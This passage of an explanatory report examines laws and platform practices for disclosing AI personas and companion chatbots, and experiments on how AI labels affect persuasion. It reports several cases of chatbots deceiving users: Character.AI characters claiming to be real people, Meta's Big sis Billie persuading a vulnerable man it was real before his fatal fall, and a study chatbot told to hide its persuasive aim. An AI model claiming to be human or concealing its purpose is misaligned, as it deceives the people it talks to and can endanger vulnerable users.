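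Few people talk to anyone for three hours without a break. A follower who chats for half an hour every evening for 60 days spends 30 hours in conversation but never reaches the three-hour mark. In New York, the follower gets 60 notices, one at the start of each evening's chat. Washington's law produces the same number if each evening counts as a new interaction. In California, an adult might get a single notice, or none if a reasonable person would not be misled. Because New York's limit is one opening notice a day, someone who opens the app 20 times on a bad day may see the notice only the first time.

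It isn't clear when an interaction ends. A session in an app has a beginning and an end, but a WhatsApp thread can stay open for years. Gluck raises this problem with California's three-hour reminders for minors, because SB 243 does not define how long a pause must be before the timer restarts. An operator who reads the law literally could restart it after a short break, such as dinner.

The EU sets no fixed interval for reminders. In paragraph 40 of its guidelines, the European Commission accepts a single prominent notice before the first interaction in most cases, but thinks riskier settings are likely to need periodic reminders. It names AI companions, because users may become attached to them, and its other examples include health advice and conversations with children or elderly people. Without a fixed interval, a provider can place a reminder where it would be useful, such as just before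 a recommendation. But the provider cannot be sure it has done enough, and an inspector has no set interval to check against.

The Commission also warns that people may stop noticing a banner they see too often. Experiments can test whether repeated reminders make any difference to users, but the state legislatures acted without waiting for that evidence.

### China's reminders

China's rules for AI companions are final, although some widely read accounts describe an earlier draft. Five government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. Duball reported in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the measures took effect on 15 July. They apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer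 service that does not involve such interaction.

Article 18 contains three duties, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates in full:

- The provider must take effective measures to tell users that they are interacting with an AI service and not a natural person.
- If the provider finds that a user is showing signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind the user, by a pop-up window or similar means, that the content comes from AI.
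- After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user to pay attention to the time.

The two-hour reminder is therefore about how long someone has been using the service, and it need not mention that the companion is artificial. Scientific American's *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone* gave a different impression of the December 2025 draft, reporting that services would have to tell users they were talking to AI at login and again every two hours. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the draft did include pop-ups at first use and at each new login, but the final text leaves them out.

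Lawyers also differ slightly on who gets the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the steps for users who show signs of dependence. Just Security reports that it applies to everyone, regardless of age. This reading fits the text better, because City-Yuwa's translation puts the reminder in a separate sentence without the dependence condition.

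The pop-up for dependent users is the only reminder in these laws that depends on the user's state, so it should reach the people who need it most without interrupting others. But to send it, the provider must monitor conversations for signs of dependence, and the same information would help a company sell to people when they are vulnerable. The measures require consent before a provider shares a user's conversations with a third party, unless another law allows it, but a company that both runs the companion and sells the product doesn't need to share them.

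China may add rules for the visual side of these characters. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Han Kun, describes draft measures on "digital virtual humans" that the Cyberspace Administration published for comment in spring 2026.

### When a user asks "Are you real?"

A user who asks a persona whether it is human wants to be told at that moment. A language model may answer falsely because it produces text that fits the character it has been instructed to play, and a character with a home city and a morning routine would normally say yes.

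Washington's law deals with this most directly. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, "including when asked," and from producing anything else that conflicts with the notice. The rule protects adults as well as minors. It requires only reasonable measures because no operator can guarantee every sentence a language model writes. An operator that tested the chatbot with a few hundred ways of asking whether it is human and blocked the false answers would have a good case that it had complied, but an operator that instructed it to stay in character would not.

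The second half of Washington's rule could have wider effects. "Sorry, I slept badly" is not a claim to be human, but it conflicts with a notice that the speaker is software. Read strictly, the rule would stop a companion from claiming any bodily experience. It also has no exception for role-play, so a companion playing a Victorian sea captain at an adult's request might have to admit to being a program. A court would probably make an exception for a game that the user started.

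Oregon requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent false statements about whether the user is talking to a machine, but only if they know or have reason to believe that the user is a minor. New York's companion law and California's SB 243 do not regulate how a chatbot answers when a user asks whether it is a machine. SB 243 does require notice if a reasonable person would be misled, however, and a chatbot's claim to be human makes that more likely.

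The European Commission expects providers to design systems that disclose they are machines whenever someone asks. Unlike Washington, it also expects disclosure when nobody asks but the conversation suggests that the user is confused or likely to be misled. For example, if a follower writes "You must be freezing in that dress," the system should correct the misunderstanding.

### Saying who the machine works for

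A notice such as "You are talking to an AI" satisfies every identity disclosure rule in the four states, but it does not identify the seller. An operator that discloses its bot is also safe from liability under SB 1001, even if the customer doesn't know whose bot it is.

The EU guidelines come closest to closing this gap. In paragraph 31, the European Commission writes that AI agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting," so that people know where an agent's actions come from and who is accountable for them. Its examples of an agent's tasks include making bookings and purchases, managing correspondence and negotiating contracts.

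It is unclear which sales personas count as agents. Software that takes an order and completes the payment inside the chat, as Lu's does on WhatsApp, carries out a transaction for the shop and fits the examples well. A persona that only praises a cream and links to the shop fits less well, though "managing correspondence" might describe it. If the line falls between them, a brand could avoid this paragraph's requirement to name itself by moving the checkout to another page. That would be odd, because the customer needs the information before deciding to buy.

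The legal basis is also thin. Article 50(1) requires providers to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system, but does not mention whom the system represents. The Commission added that part by interpretation, in guidelines that do not bind the courts. A company would have a better argument against this interpretation than against the Commission's position on whether invented people "exist," which is at least based on a word in the Act.

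Oregon may give minors some protection, because the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent a "material misrepresentation" about the companion's identity, including when a minor asks about it directly. If a fifteen-year-old asks, "Do you work for the company?" and the chatbot replies, "No, I just love their stuff," that is arguably a misrepresentation of identity. The rule does not require the chatbot to disclose its connection to the company without being asked.

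For everyone else, the duty to name the seller comes from advertising law. The FTC's Endorsement Guides and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive apply to chats as well as feeds, and neither the companion laws nor Article 50 displaces them. SB 243 states that its duties are in addition to those under other laws. EU consumer law can require a further disclosure for companions that charge a subscription. According to the Commission, the use of AI may be an essential characteristic of the service, in which case the trader must disclose it before the customer is bound by a contract, even if the chat is obviously artificial.

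### Lawsuits and penalties

The best-known lawsuit over an AI companion did not rely on any of these laws. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son. The app displayed a reminder that everything the characters said was made up, but according to the complaint, the characters presented themselves as real people, including a psychotherapist. Garcia's claims included product liability, negligence and a breach of Florida's consumer law. A federal judge allowed most of them to proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the reminder was adequate.

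Under the new laws, a plaintiff would not have to prove that the missing notice made the product defective. But a plaintiff in California must have suffered an "injury in fact" as a result of the violation. A customer who bought a $30 serum because a friendly woman seemed to recommend it has lost $30 and could claim the $1,000 minimum. The missing notice probably caused no loss to a customer who knew all along that the woman was software.

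SB 243's minimum damages of $1,000 per violation make group claims attractive to lawyers. If 10,000 customers each proved one violation and an injury, the damages would be at least $10 million. The law does not specify whether a missing notice counts as one violation per user, per conversation or per day, and appeal courts have had little time to decide.

Washington's law is weaker for individuals. Gluck notes that it has no fixed damages and suggests that the $1,000 minimum in California and Oregon may give people a stronger incentive to sue. Washington's Consumer Protection Act also limits private suits to people injured in their business or property. Someone who bought nothing but was humiliated to discover that a confidant was a program would have no claim there, though Oregon's wording, "other injury in fact," might allow one.

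New York's attorney general enforces the law and may act against an operator that has broken it or is about to, according to the statutory text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*. The daily penalty gives operators a reason to fix a missing notice quickly. At the maximum rate of $15,000 a day, a notice missing for 30 days would cost an operator $450,000.

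China's fines are small by comparison. Latham & Watkins puts them at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious cases or for refusing to correct the problem, and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. Authorities can also order the provider to stop the service, which would hurt a popular app far more than the fine. The firm doubts that the measures apply to companies that run their services from abroad.

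### Mara in the private chat

Mara remembers followers, discusses their lives and can ask unprompted how they slept, so the chat is probably a companion under all four state laws. The customer service exclusions are unlikely to help the brand. In New York, and in Washington from January, the notice must appear at the start even if the follower already knows that Mara is software. In California and Oregon, Mara's photorealistic face would make it hard to argue that no reasonable person would be misled. The EU would require a notice at the start, probably with reminders, and a truthful answer to "Are you real?" None of the four state laws expressly requires the brand to tell an adult follower that it owns Mara. The Commission's guidelines do if Mara counts as an agent, for example because the chat takes orders. Otherwise, that disclosure depends on the FTC's Guides or the EU directive. One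 sentence could make both disclosures: "Mara is an AI character that belongs to the company selling this serum."

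## How platforms collect, detect and display AI labels

Most people come across synthetic personas on social media, so whether they see a label depends largely on the platform. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) divides the process into four steps. First, the software that generates a picture or video marks the file as synthetic. Next, the advertiser or creator declares the use of AI when uploading it. The platform then checks the file for marks, and may also run a classifier, a program that estimates from the picture itself whether AI made it. Finally, the platform displays a label. If the file has no mark and the uploader declares nothing, the platform can rely only on a classifier.

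### Marks in the file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, sets the main standard for metadata about a file's origin. An image generator that follows the standard attaches a record of which tool made the picture and whether AI created or edited it. The record includes a cryptographic signature and a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the picture. If someone alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches, so the record is hard to forge.

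However, the record is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture and not in it. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and many apps discard metadata when they compress or convert a file. PodcastVideos reports that in 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded one AI-generated video to eight platforms. Most stripped or ignored the metadata, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic.

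Google's SynthID watermarks an image by making tiny changes to its pixels, which form a pattern that people cannot see but Google's detector can find. PPC Land's *Google adds How this ad was made AI labels* (2026) describes the watermark as designed to survive cropping, compression and reformatting, so it should usually survive a screenshot too. Heavier changes, such as redrawing the picture with another image generator, can weaken the pattern until the detector misses it.

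Since December 2025, people have been able to upload a video to Google's Gemini and ask whether it contains a SynthID watermark. A negative answer does not prove the video is real, because another company's software may have made it. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, looked for detectors from thirteen companies. It found six and fooled all but one.

Neither method works if the generator adds no mark or adds one that other platforms do not read. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator found in March 2026 that Meta's own image generator did not seem to attach C2PA records. The generator instead used a metadata field defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a news-industry standards body. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated,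 but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

### What creators and advertisers have to declare

Many files arrive without a readable mark, so platforms also rely on declarations. The table summarises their rules as of autumn 2026. It draws on Meta's help pages, YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* and Google's *AI Transparency in ads*. The TikTok rows use TikTok's help page on disclaimers and its community guidelines as quoted by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. They also use summaries by two marketing agencies, Stellar Search's *TikTok's AI ad disclosure rules are live* (2026) and one by Common Thread Collective.

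| | What the uploader must declare | Does an invented person count? | Where the label appears | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram and Facebook posts | Realistic video and audio, but not images | Yes, in video; Instagram also has a label for whole profiles | On the post if AI created the content; in a menu if AI only modified it | Unspecified "penalties"; unlabelled Instagram profiles lose recommendations |
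| Advertisements on Meta | Political advertisements only; a checkbox for others in some regions | Not addressed | In a menu, and sometimes next to "Sponsored" | None announced for ordinary advertisements |
| YouTube videos | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | Probably | Below the player, or on the video itself for Shorts | For repeated failures: a compulsory label, removal or loss of advertising income |
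| TikTok posts | Realistic people or scenes | Yes | On the post | Removal |
| Advertisements on TikTok | Realistic AI-generated content, since 21 July 2026 | Yes | At the bottom of the video throughout | Removal, reduced reach, and eventually a ban |
| Google Ads | Election advertisements, and whatever local law requires | Depends on local law | In a menu, and on the advertisement in some places | None announced for ordinary advertisements |

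TikTok has the clearest rule on invented people. It requires a label when AI is used "to realistically depict people or scenes," whether or not the person exists. YouTube's rule includes "a realistic scene that didn't actually occur," which covers a clip of Mara applying serum at a bathroom mirror. Most of YouTube's examples, though, involve real people, places or institutions, such as a match between two professional tennis players.

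YouTube exempts beauty filters as minor edits, so a human influencer may not have to declare that software smoothed her skin. But the exemption does not cover edits that could mislead viewers about what happened, so a filtered "after" shot in a serum advertisement might still need a declaration.

Meta's exemption for images leaves a larger gap, because virtual influencers post so many photographs. Instagram partly filled it at the end of August 2026 with a rule for whole accounts. In May it had introduced a voluntary "AI creator" label, which Social Media Today says was for people who regularly use AI tools. Instagram then renamed the label "AI-generated profile." According to Net Influencer, it now indicates that the person featured "was generated or substantially created with AI." Human creators who merely use AI tools do not need it.

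If Instagram detects an unlabelled AI-generated person, it can stop recommending the account in places such as Reels and Explore, where new followers would find it. The operator can make the account eligible again by adding the label, or appeal if Instagram has made a mistake, as TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* explains. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* quotes Instagram's reason: people dislike finding out late that a profile that seems human features an AI-generated person.

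This rule applies to a virtual influencer's photographs and unsponsored videos, which New York's and California's laws may not cover. The penalty is serious for an account that depends on free recommendations, but it may matter much less to a brand that pays to show the same character in advertisements.

### False declarations

Some brands have a reason not to declare AI use. The *Guardian* investigation of June 2026 found brands presenting AI-generated people as real customers in advertising in Britain. OECD's *Brands Use Undisclosed AI-Generated Influencers in Social Media Marketing* (2026) adds that the content creators had signed non-disclosure agreements, so the people best placed to expose a missing declaration had agreed not to.

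PYMNTS notes that no British regulation requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated content. Britain does prohibit traders from posing as consumers, but enforcement depends on someone discovering the deception, which can be difficult. In a test by the consumer group Which?, 70% of people misjudged at least one of the real and fake videos they were shown. This does not mean that 70% would be fooled by any particular video.

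Platforms do little to check what advertisers tell them. TechWyse's *Google Rolls Out AI Content Labels Across Five Ad Platforms* reports that Google has said it will not verify whether advertisers label their material accurately. Google also warns in *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) that using its label setting does not guarantee compliance with the law. According to Rijo, advertisers in two of Google's ad systems can mark a file "synthetic" or "not synthetic" but cannot later return the field to blank. A prosecutor might use that record as evidence if a brand falsely marked an AI-generated woman "not synthetic."

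Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* states that the company will reject a political advertisement if it finds that the advertiser failed to make a required AI disclosure. TechWyse's *Google and Meta Turn AI Ad Disclosure Into Campaign Data* notes that neither Meta nor Google has announced such a policy for all commercial advertisements.

### How much AI content gets a label

Indicator has run two audits using AI-generated files that it made and posted itself. For the first, published in October 2025, it made 516 posts over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, although it had announced 17 months earlier that it was starting to read C2PA metadata (TikTok, 2024). Google and Meta often failed to label content from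 their own generators.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes the second audit, from March 2026, which used more than 200 new images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the files posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that had not improved since October. Whether a file got a label depended on the generator, the device used to upload it and the platform.

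LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything OpenAI's models had made, according to IPTC, so automatic labelling can work when the generator adds a mark that the platform reads. But files from three large companies are an easy test, and a brand that wants to pass off a generated customer as real can choose software that adds no mark.

In AI Forensics' study of platform search results, about half of the TikTok posts with synthetic imagery had an AI label. On Instagram, 23% did, but that was three of only 13 posts. Accounts that specialise in automated AI content produced more than 80% of the synthetic TikTok posts in the sample. These figures may miss convincing fakes, because researchers can count only the AI content they recognise.

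These audits tested ordinary posts, not paid advertisements, and Indicator's two audits predate both Instagram's profile rule and YouTube's May 2026 change. In *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), YouTube announced that it would automatically label videos if its systems detected significant photorealistic AI use that the creator had not declared. Creators can remove a label they think is wrong in most cases, but not if C2PA metadata identifies the video as fully AI-generated or if they made it with YouTube's own tools. This gives dishonest creators a reason to strip the metadata, because a label based only on YouTube's classifier is easier to remove.

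The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, has criticised Meta for relying on users to declare AI-generated content and on referrals to its policy staff. It called these methods "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for the amount of such content and the speed at which it spreads.

### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Platforms can also label too much, as Meta did in 2024. The case began with an edited video that falsely suggested inappropriate behaviour by President Biden. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the Oversight Board agreed in February 2024 that the video did not break Meta's rules, which covered only alterations made with AI. The Board recommended labelling misleading altered media instead of removing it. In May, Meta began labelling content "Made with AI" when it detected certain metadata or the uploader said AI had generated it.

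Meta's "Made with AI" label soon appeared on genuine photographs that photographers had retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill, which can replace a small part of a picture. The metadata correctly recorded that the software had used AI, but the label suggested that the whole picture was artificial. After photographers complained, Meta renamed the label "AI info" on 1 July 2024.

The new name covers both a retouched photograph and an invented woman, so it is as vague as the Chinese and Indian labels. Meta now partly separates the two by moving the label to a menu if the metadata shows that AI only modified the content. This is fair to a photographer who removed a stray cable, but the label may also move to the menu when AI has perfected a real model's skin in a skin cream ad, which is less helpful to shoppers.

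Classifiers involve a similar compromise. Suppose 5% of posts are AI-generated, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of genuine posts. Out of a million posts, it would correctly label 45,000 and wrongly label 9,500, so about one label in six would be wrong. The platform could set the classifier to flag only clearer cases, but more synthetic people would then go unlabelled.

### Labels that people have to look for

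Meta has extended AI labels to more advertisements while making many of the labels harder to find. In *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products*, Pavón (2025) promised that if Meta's own tools put a photorealistic human in an advertisement, the label would appear next to the word "Sponsored" and not in a menu. The policy did not yet cover advertisements made with other companies' software. Meta began detecting those too in June 2026, but it placed the labels on an "About this ad" screen behind a three-dot menu. According to Meta's current help page, which no longer mentions photorealistic humans, a label only "sometimes" appears next to "Sponsored".

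In places with disclosure laws, advertisers may be able to tick a box declaring their use of AI. Jon Loomer Digital's *AI Disclosure Checkbox, ChatGPT Attribution, and More* quotes Meta as saying that the label will then appear next to "Sponsored." If the advertiser does not declare the AI but Meta detects it, the label goes in the menu. Advertisers who declare their use of AI can therefore end up with more visible labels than those who don't. Loomer, who advises advertisers, does not expect anyone to take the steps needed to find the label in the menu.

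People rarely tap AI labels on ordinary posts for more information, according to Meta's figures. Over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed "AI info" labels more than a trillion times, and users clicked or otherwise acted on them about 60 million times, or roughly once every 17,000 displays. On Facebook, the rate was about once every 15,000. People can read a visible label without tapping it, so these figures do not measure how many noticed the labels. But they suggest that very few people would open a menu to look for a label they could not see.

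Google takes a similar approach. In *Expanding AI transparency in ads*, Sharma (2026) announced a "How this ad was made" panel that people worldwide can open from a menu on Google's ads. Google may also label the ad itself where local rules require it. *Google Adds AI Transparency Features for Ad Placements*, from Advertising Law Updates, gives the EU, India and New York as examples. PPC Land points out that the same video could have a visible label in Paris but only a menu entry in Toronto. A menu entry alone would not satisfy the AI Act in the EU.

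Advertisers can make an AI label easy to find by writing it into the picture. Google's advertising policies restrict text overlays and watermarks, but since July 2026 the company has made an exception for AI labels. TikTok's label for advertisements is also easy to find because it stays at the bottom of the video for as long as the advertisement runs.

An AI label does not replace a commercial disclosure. TikTok's *About the Commercial Content Disclosure setting for advertisers* describes separate settings for paid partnerships and other commercial content, so a promotional video with a generated woman needs a commercial label as well as an AI label. The "Sponsored" label on Meta marks a post as an advertisement but does not show that the advertiser owns the character in it. Meta plans to name the payer or beneficiary, when available, on the "About this ad" screen.

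### Characters that chat

For text chats, platforms put a notice in the chat window because they cannot mark a short typed reply the way they mark a video. Since December 2024, Character.AI has told users in every chat that the character is not a real person and that they should treat what it says as fiction. Characters with names such as "therapist" or "doctor" get an additional warning.

A chatbot character can contradict the notice that labels it as AI. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal standards placed no restriction on chatbots telling users they were real people. Meta's character Big sis Billie had repeatedly told a cognitively impaired retired man in New Jersey that it was real, and had invited him to an address in New York. He fell on his way there and later died. The chat had a notice that its messages were AI-generated, but the character's first few messages pushed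 the notice off the screen.

### Mara across the platforms

On Instagram, the brand should turn on the "AI-generated profile" label and declare Mara's realistic videos and voice recordings, though Meta does not require a declaration for photographs. TikTok requires an AI label on realistic-looking posts and advertisements. YouTube probably requires one for the clip at the mirror. On Meta, the same advertisement may have a visible label in New York but only a menu entry in London. The brand could make the disclosure the same everywhere by writing "AI character owned by the maker of this serum" across the video. Those words would also remain visible in screenshots and tell viewers who owns Mara, which none of the platforms' AI labels does. In the private chat, the brand would have to add the notice itself and make sure Mara never claims to be human.

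## What happens when people are told: the experiments

People are more likely to learn something new from a label in a feed than in a chat, so a label that works in a feed may have no effect in a chat. A study overview from the Technical University of Munich reports that people thought about 59% of AI-generated advertisements might be human work. In a chatbot experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 98% of the participants who saw no label knew they were talking to software.

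### Labels on virtual influencers

*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* describes a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers. The researchers varied how human the virtual influencer looked and whether people were told it was AI. More human-looking characters got more engagement. Disclosure reduced link clicks and three-second video plays, particularly for highly realistic characters. After a further online experiment, the researchers concluded that this happened because disclosure contradicted people's expectations and left them with negative feelings.

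That fits the idea that a label matters when it tells people something they didn't know. The penalty for disclosure may also fade with experience. Among people who had interacted with virtual influencers before, highly realistic characters with a disclosure drew more engagement than less human-looking ones. A label on Mara's posts might therefore put off people new to virtual influencers but make little difference to those who already follow several.

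How noticeable the label is also matters. *Disclosing the virtual nature of virtual influencers* (2025) reports two online experiments with American women aged 18 to 34 who use Instagram. In the first, 245 participants saw a virtual influencer with a prominent disclosure, a virtual influencer with a subtle one, or a human influencer. Those who saw the prominent disclosure found the influencer less credible than the other two groups did, and this lower credibility worsened their attitude to the brand and reduced their intention to buy. In the second experiment, with 429 participants, a digital character fared no better when it promoted a digital product.

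One likely reason a subtle label harms credibility less is that fewer people notice and understand it. If so, it is a worse disclosure, even though an advertiser could conclude from this result that subtle labels are better.

These experiments varied the identity label, while *Novelty vs. trust in virtual influencers* varied whether sponsorship was disclosed, for both human-like and anime-like characters. When the sponsorship was undisclosed, the human-like characters produced more engagement and a stronger intention to buy, because people trusted them more. Disclosing the sponsorship removed that advantage.

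None of these experiments varied both labels at once, so they cannot show how people would react to "AI character owned by the maker of this serum." The two disclosures might reinforce each other, or the surprise of learning that Mara is artificial might distract people from who owns her. *Authenticity across human and synthetic influencers*, a review of influencer research, calls the evidence on such disclosures mixed and notes that different disclosures resolve different uncertainties.

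### Labels on AI-made advertisements

Researchers at New York University and Emory University compared advertisements made by human experts with ones modified by AI and ones made entirely by AI. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the fully AI-made advertisements increased click-through rates by up to 19% over the human-made ones. Telling people about the AI reduced click-through rates by 31.5%, a figure that The Decoder attributes to the researchers' field test. If a human-made advertisement gets 1,000 clicks and an unlabelled AI version gets 1,190, a 31.5% reduction would leave the labelled AI version with about 815, so disclosure would more than cancel the benefit of using AI.

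MediaScience, an advertising research company, got a very different result. It showed video advertisements to 900 Americans with one of four AI labels or none:

- text in the first three seconds
- text from the fourth to the sixth second
- text throughout
- an icon throughout

EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers* reports that none of the labels made a significant difference. With or without a label, people remembered and liked the advertisements about equally well, thought about as highly of their production, and were about as likely to recognise, like and choose the brand.

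Several things could explain why the field test and MediaScience's study disagree. If MediaScience divided its participants evenly, each of the five groups had about 180 people, enough to detect a moderate decline but not a small one. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a label could make people less curious to click without changing what they think of the brand. MediaScience also has a commercial interest in the result. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* notes that the company ran the research with its own AI video platform, MediaPet, and the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research centre at Adelaide University. The field test is better evidence about clicks, while MediaScience's result is a reason not to assume that a label damages everything an advertiser cares about.

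Other experiments measured how labels affect what people think. In *Disclaimer! This content is AI-generated*, with 304 participants, an AI disclosure on an advertisement increased "attitudinal persuasion knowledge," meaning how critically people view an attempt to persuade them. So an identity label can make some people think about the advertiser's motive, a possibility that the theory of persuasion knowledge left open. In *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, labels made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly change viewers' trust or intention to share. *From AI labels to trust* reports the same pattern.

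An explanation given with a label can soften people's reaction. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment by Li and Lu on news organisations that used generated images. Readers reacted better when the organisation said it had used AI to protect people's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave only a disclaimer, but they still trusted it less than if it had used photographs. A skincare brand that could choose its wording would presumably cite privacy too, even if it mainly wanted to avoid the cost of models.

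Schilke and Reimann, cited in the same paper, found in 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. It made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A brand therefore gets little credit for honesty, and has an advantage if its competitors label their advertisements and it does not.

These experiments do not measure whether viewers ended up with more accurate beliefs about the product, so a fall in clicks does not prove that a label protects people. Someone may scroll past a labelled face cream advertisement because they realised that the skin in it is not real or because they dislike AI, and either case counts as a lost click.

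### Accuracy, and the posts without labels

The best evidence on how a general population reacts to an AI label comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), which used a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Most experiments in this field use volunteers from online panels. Participants read a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

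The label reduced the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in six rating it one point lower. Readers of the labelled version were also less interested in learning more about the policy, but the label did not significantly change their support for the policy or their general concern about online misinformation.

Wang and colleagues also gave half the participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article. They expected the explanation to make the label more damaging, but it reduced the loss of perceived accuracy. As with virtual influencers, people who knew more about the technology reacted less. In mid-2024, when the experiment ran, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. The same label might well have a smaller effect now, though only repeating the experiment could confirm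 that.

Labels can also affect the posts that don't have them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research on the "implied truth effect", in which people find items without a credibility warning more believable when other items have one, even after an explanation of how the labelling works. That research concerned warnings on disputed content, which are stronger than AI labels. If the effect carries over, patchy labelling would help dishonest advertisers. Indicator's first audit found that platforms labelled only a third of its AI-generated posts, so the other two-thirds could have passed more easily as real.

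The same paper describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb host profiles. Humans wrote all of the profiles, but the researchers attributed some to AI. This reduced trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. A feed is such a mixture. A chat where every message comes from the same software has no human messages to tell apart from AI ones, which is another reason to expect an identity label to have less effect there.

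### An identity label and an intent disclosure in the same chat

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is the most direct test of a label in conversation. They ran it from 26 to 31 July 2026, the week before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. The 1,500 participants were British adults from the online panel Prolific, with quotas for sex, age and political party.

Each participant first rated one of 60 policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot arguing for that proposal, and rated it again. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, was instructed to persuade with facts, evidence and expert opinion, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

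The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups:

- The control group (509 people) saw an ordinary chat window without a label.
- The identity group (494) first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" icon, which explained that they would be talking to a chatbot and not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds. Banners above and below the messages repeated the disclosure throughout the chat.
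- The intent group (497) saw the same card with additional text. It stated the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and explained that it would use facts and expert opinions. It also told them that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose. The banners read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion."

The server that ran the chatbot had no data on which group a participant was in, so the chatbot could not adjust its arguments to the disclosure.

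Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group. It rose by 13.1 points in the identity group, who were told that they were talking to AI, so this disclosure made practically no difference. In the intent group, who were told what the AI was trying to do, support rose by 6.3 points, half as much as in the control group.

The identity label failed because it told people nothing new. When the researchers asked participants whom they had been talking to, 98–99% of every group answered "an AI chatbot." People had not missed the label, since 97.8% of the identity group remembered it. Almost 30% of the control group also remembered seeing an AI label, although they had not been shown one.

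People who saw the intent disclosure were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, scoring 0.71 points higher than the identity group on a seven-point scale. They argued back more in their heads and found the chatbot more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. This matches what they wrote in the transcripts, where 15.5% of the intent group openly disagreed with the chatbot in phrases such as "not convinced," compared with 7.5% of the identity group. The intent group also stayed in the conversation slightly longer than the control group, so the disclosure did not work by driving people away.

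About a fifth of the intent group did not remember the disclosure. If the disclosure affected only those who remembered it, the reduction among them was about 8.6 points, compared with an average of 6.7 for the whole group in the same analysis. The intent group also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, which suggests that few businesses would volunteer such a disclosure.

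### How the equivalence test works

A label may work even if an experiment finds that it had "no significant effect." An ordinary significance test assumes that the effect is zero and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. A small or noisy experiment will often fail to reject it even when the effect is real.

In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter. They then assume that the true effect is at least that large, rather than zero, and try to reject that assumption. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction. They ran one test to see whether they could rule out that the label reduced persuasion by 3.7 points or more, and another to see whether they could rule out an increase of at least that size.

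After adjusting for participants' initial opinions, the researchers estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. (The raw averages differ by 0.5 points, but the groups started from slightly different positions.) The estimate is 3.76 points (3.1 standard errors) above the lower limit and 3.64 points (3.0 standard errors) below the upper limit. Both distances easily exceed the roughly 1.64 standard errors needed to pass each test at the usual 5% level.

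The 90% confidence interval runs from −1.97 to 2.08, entirely within the limits of −3.7 and 3.7. The label could still have changed opinions by a point or two, but the experiment rules out an effect close to the 6.8-point drop in persuasion caused by the intent disclosure.

### How far the result goes

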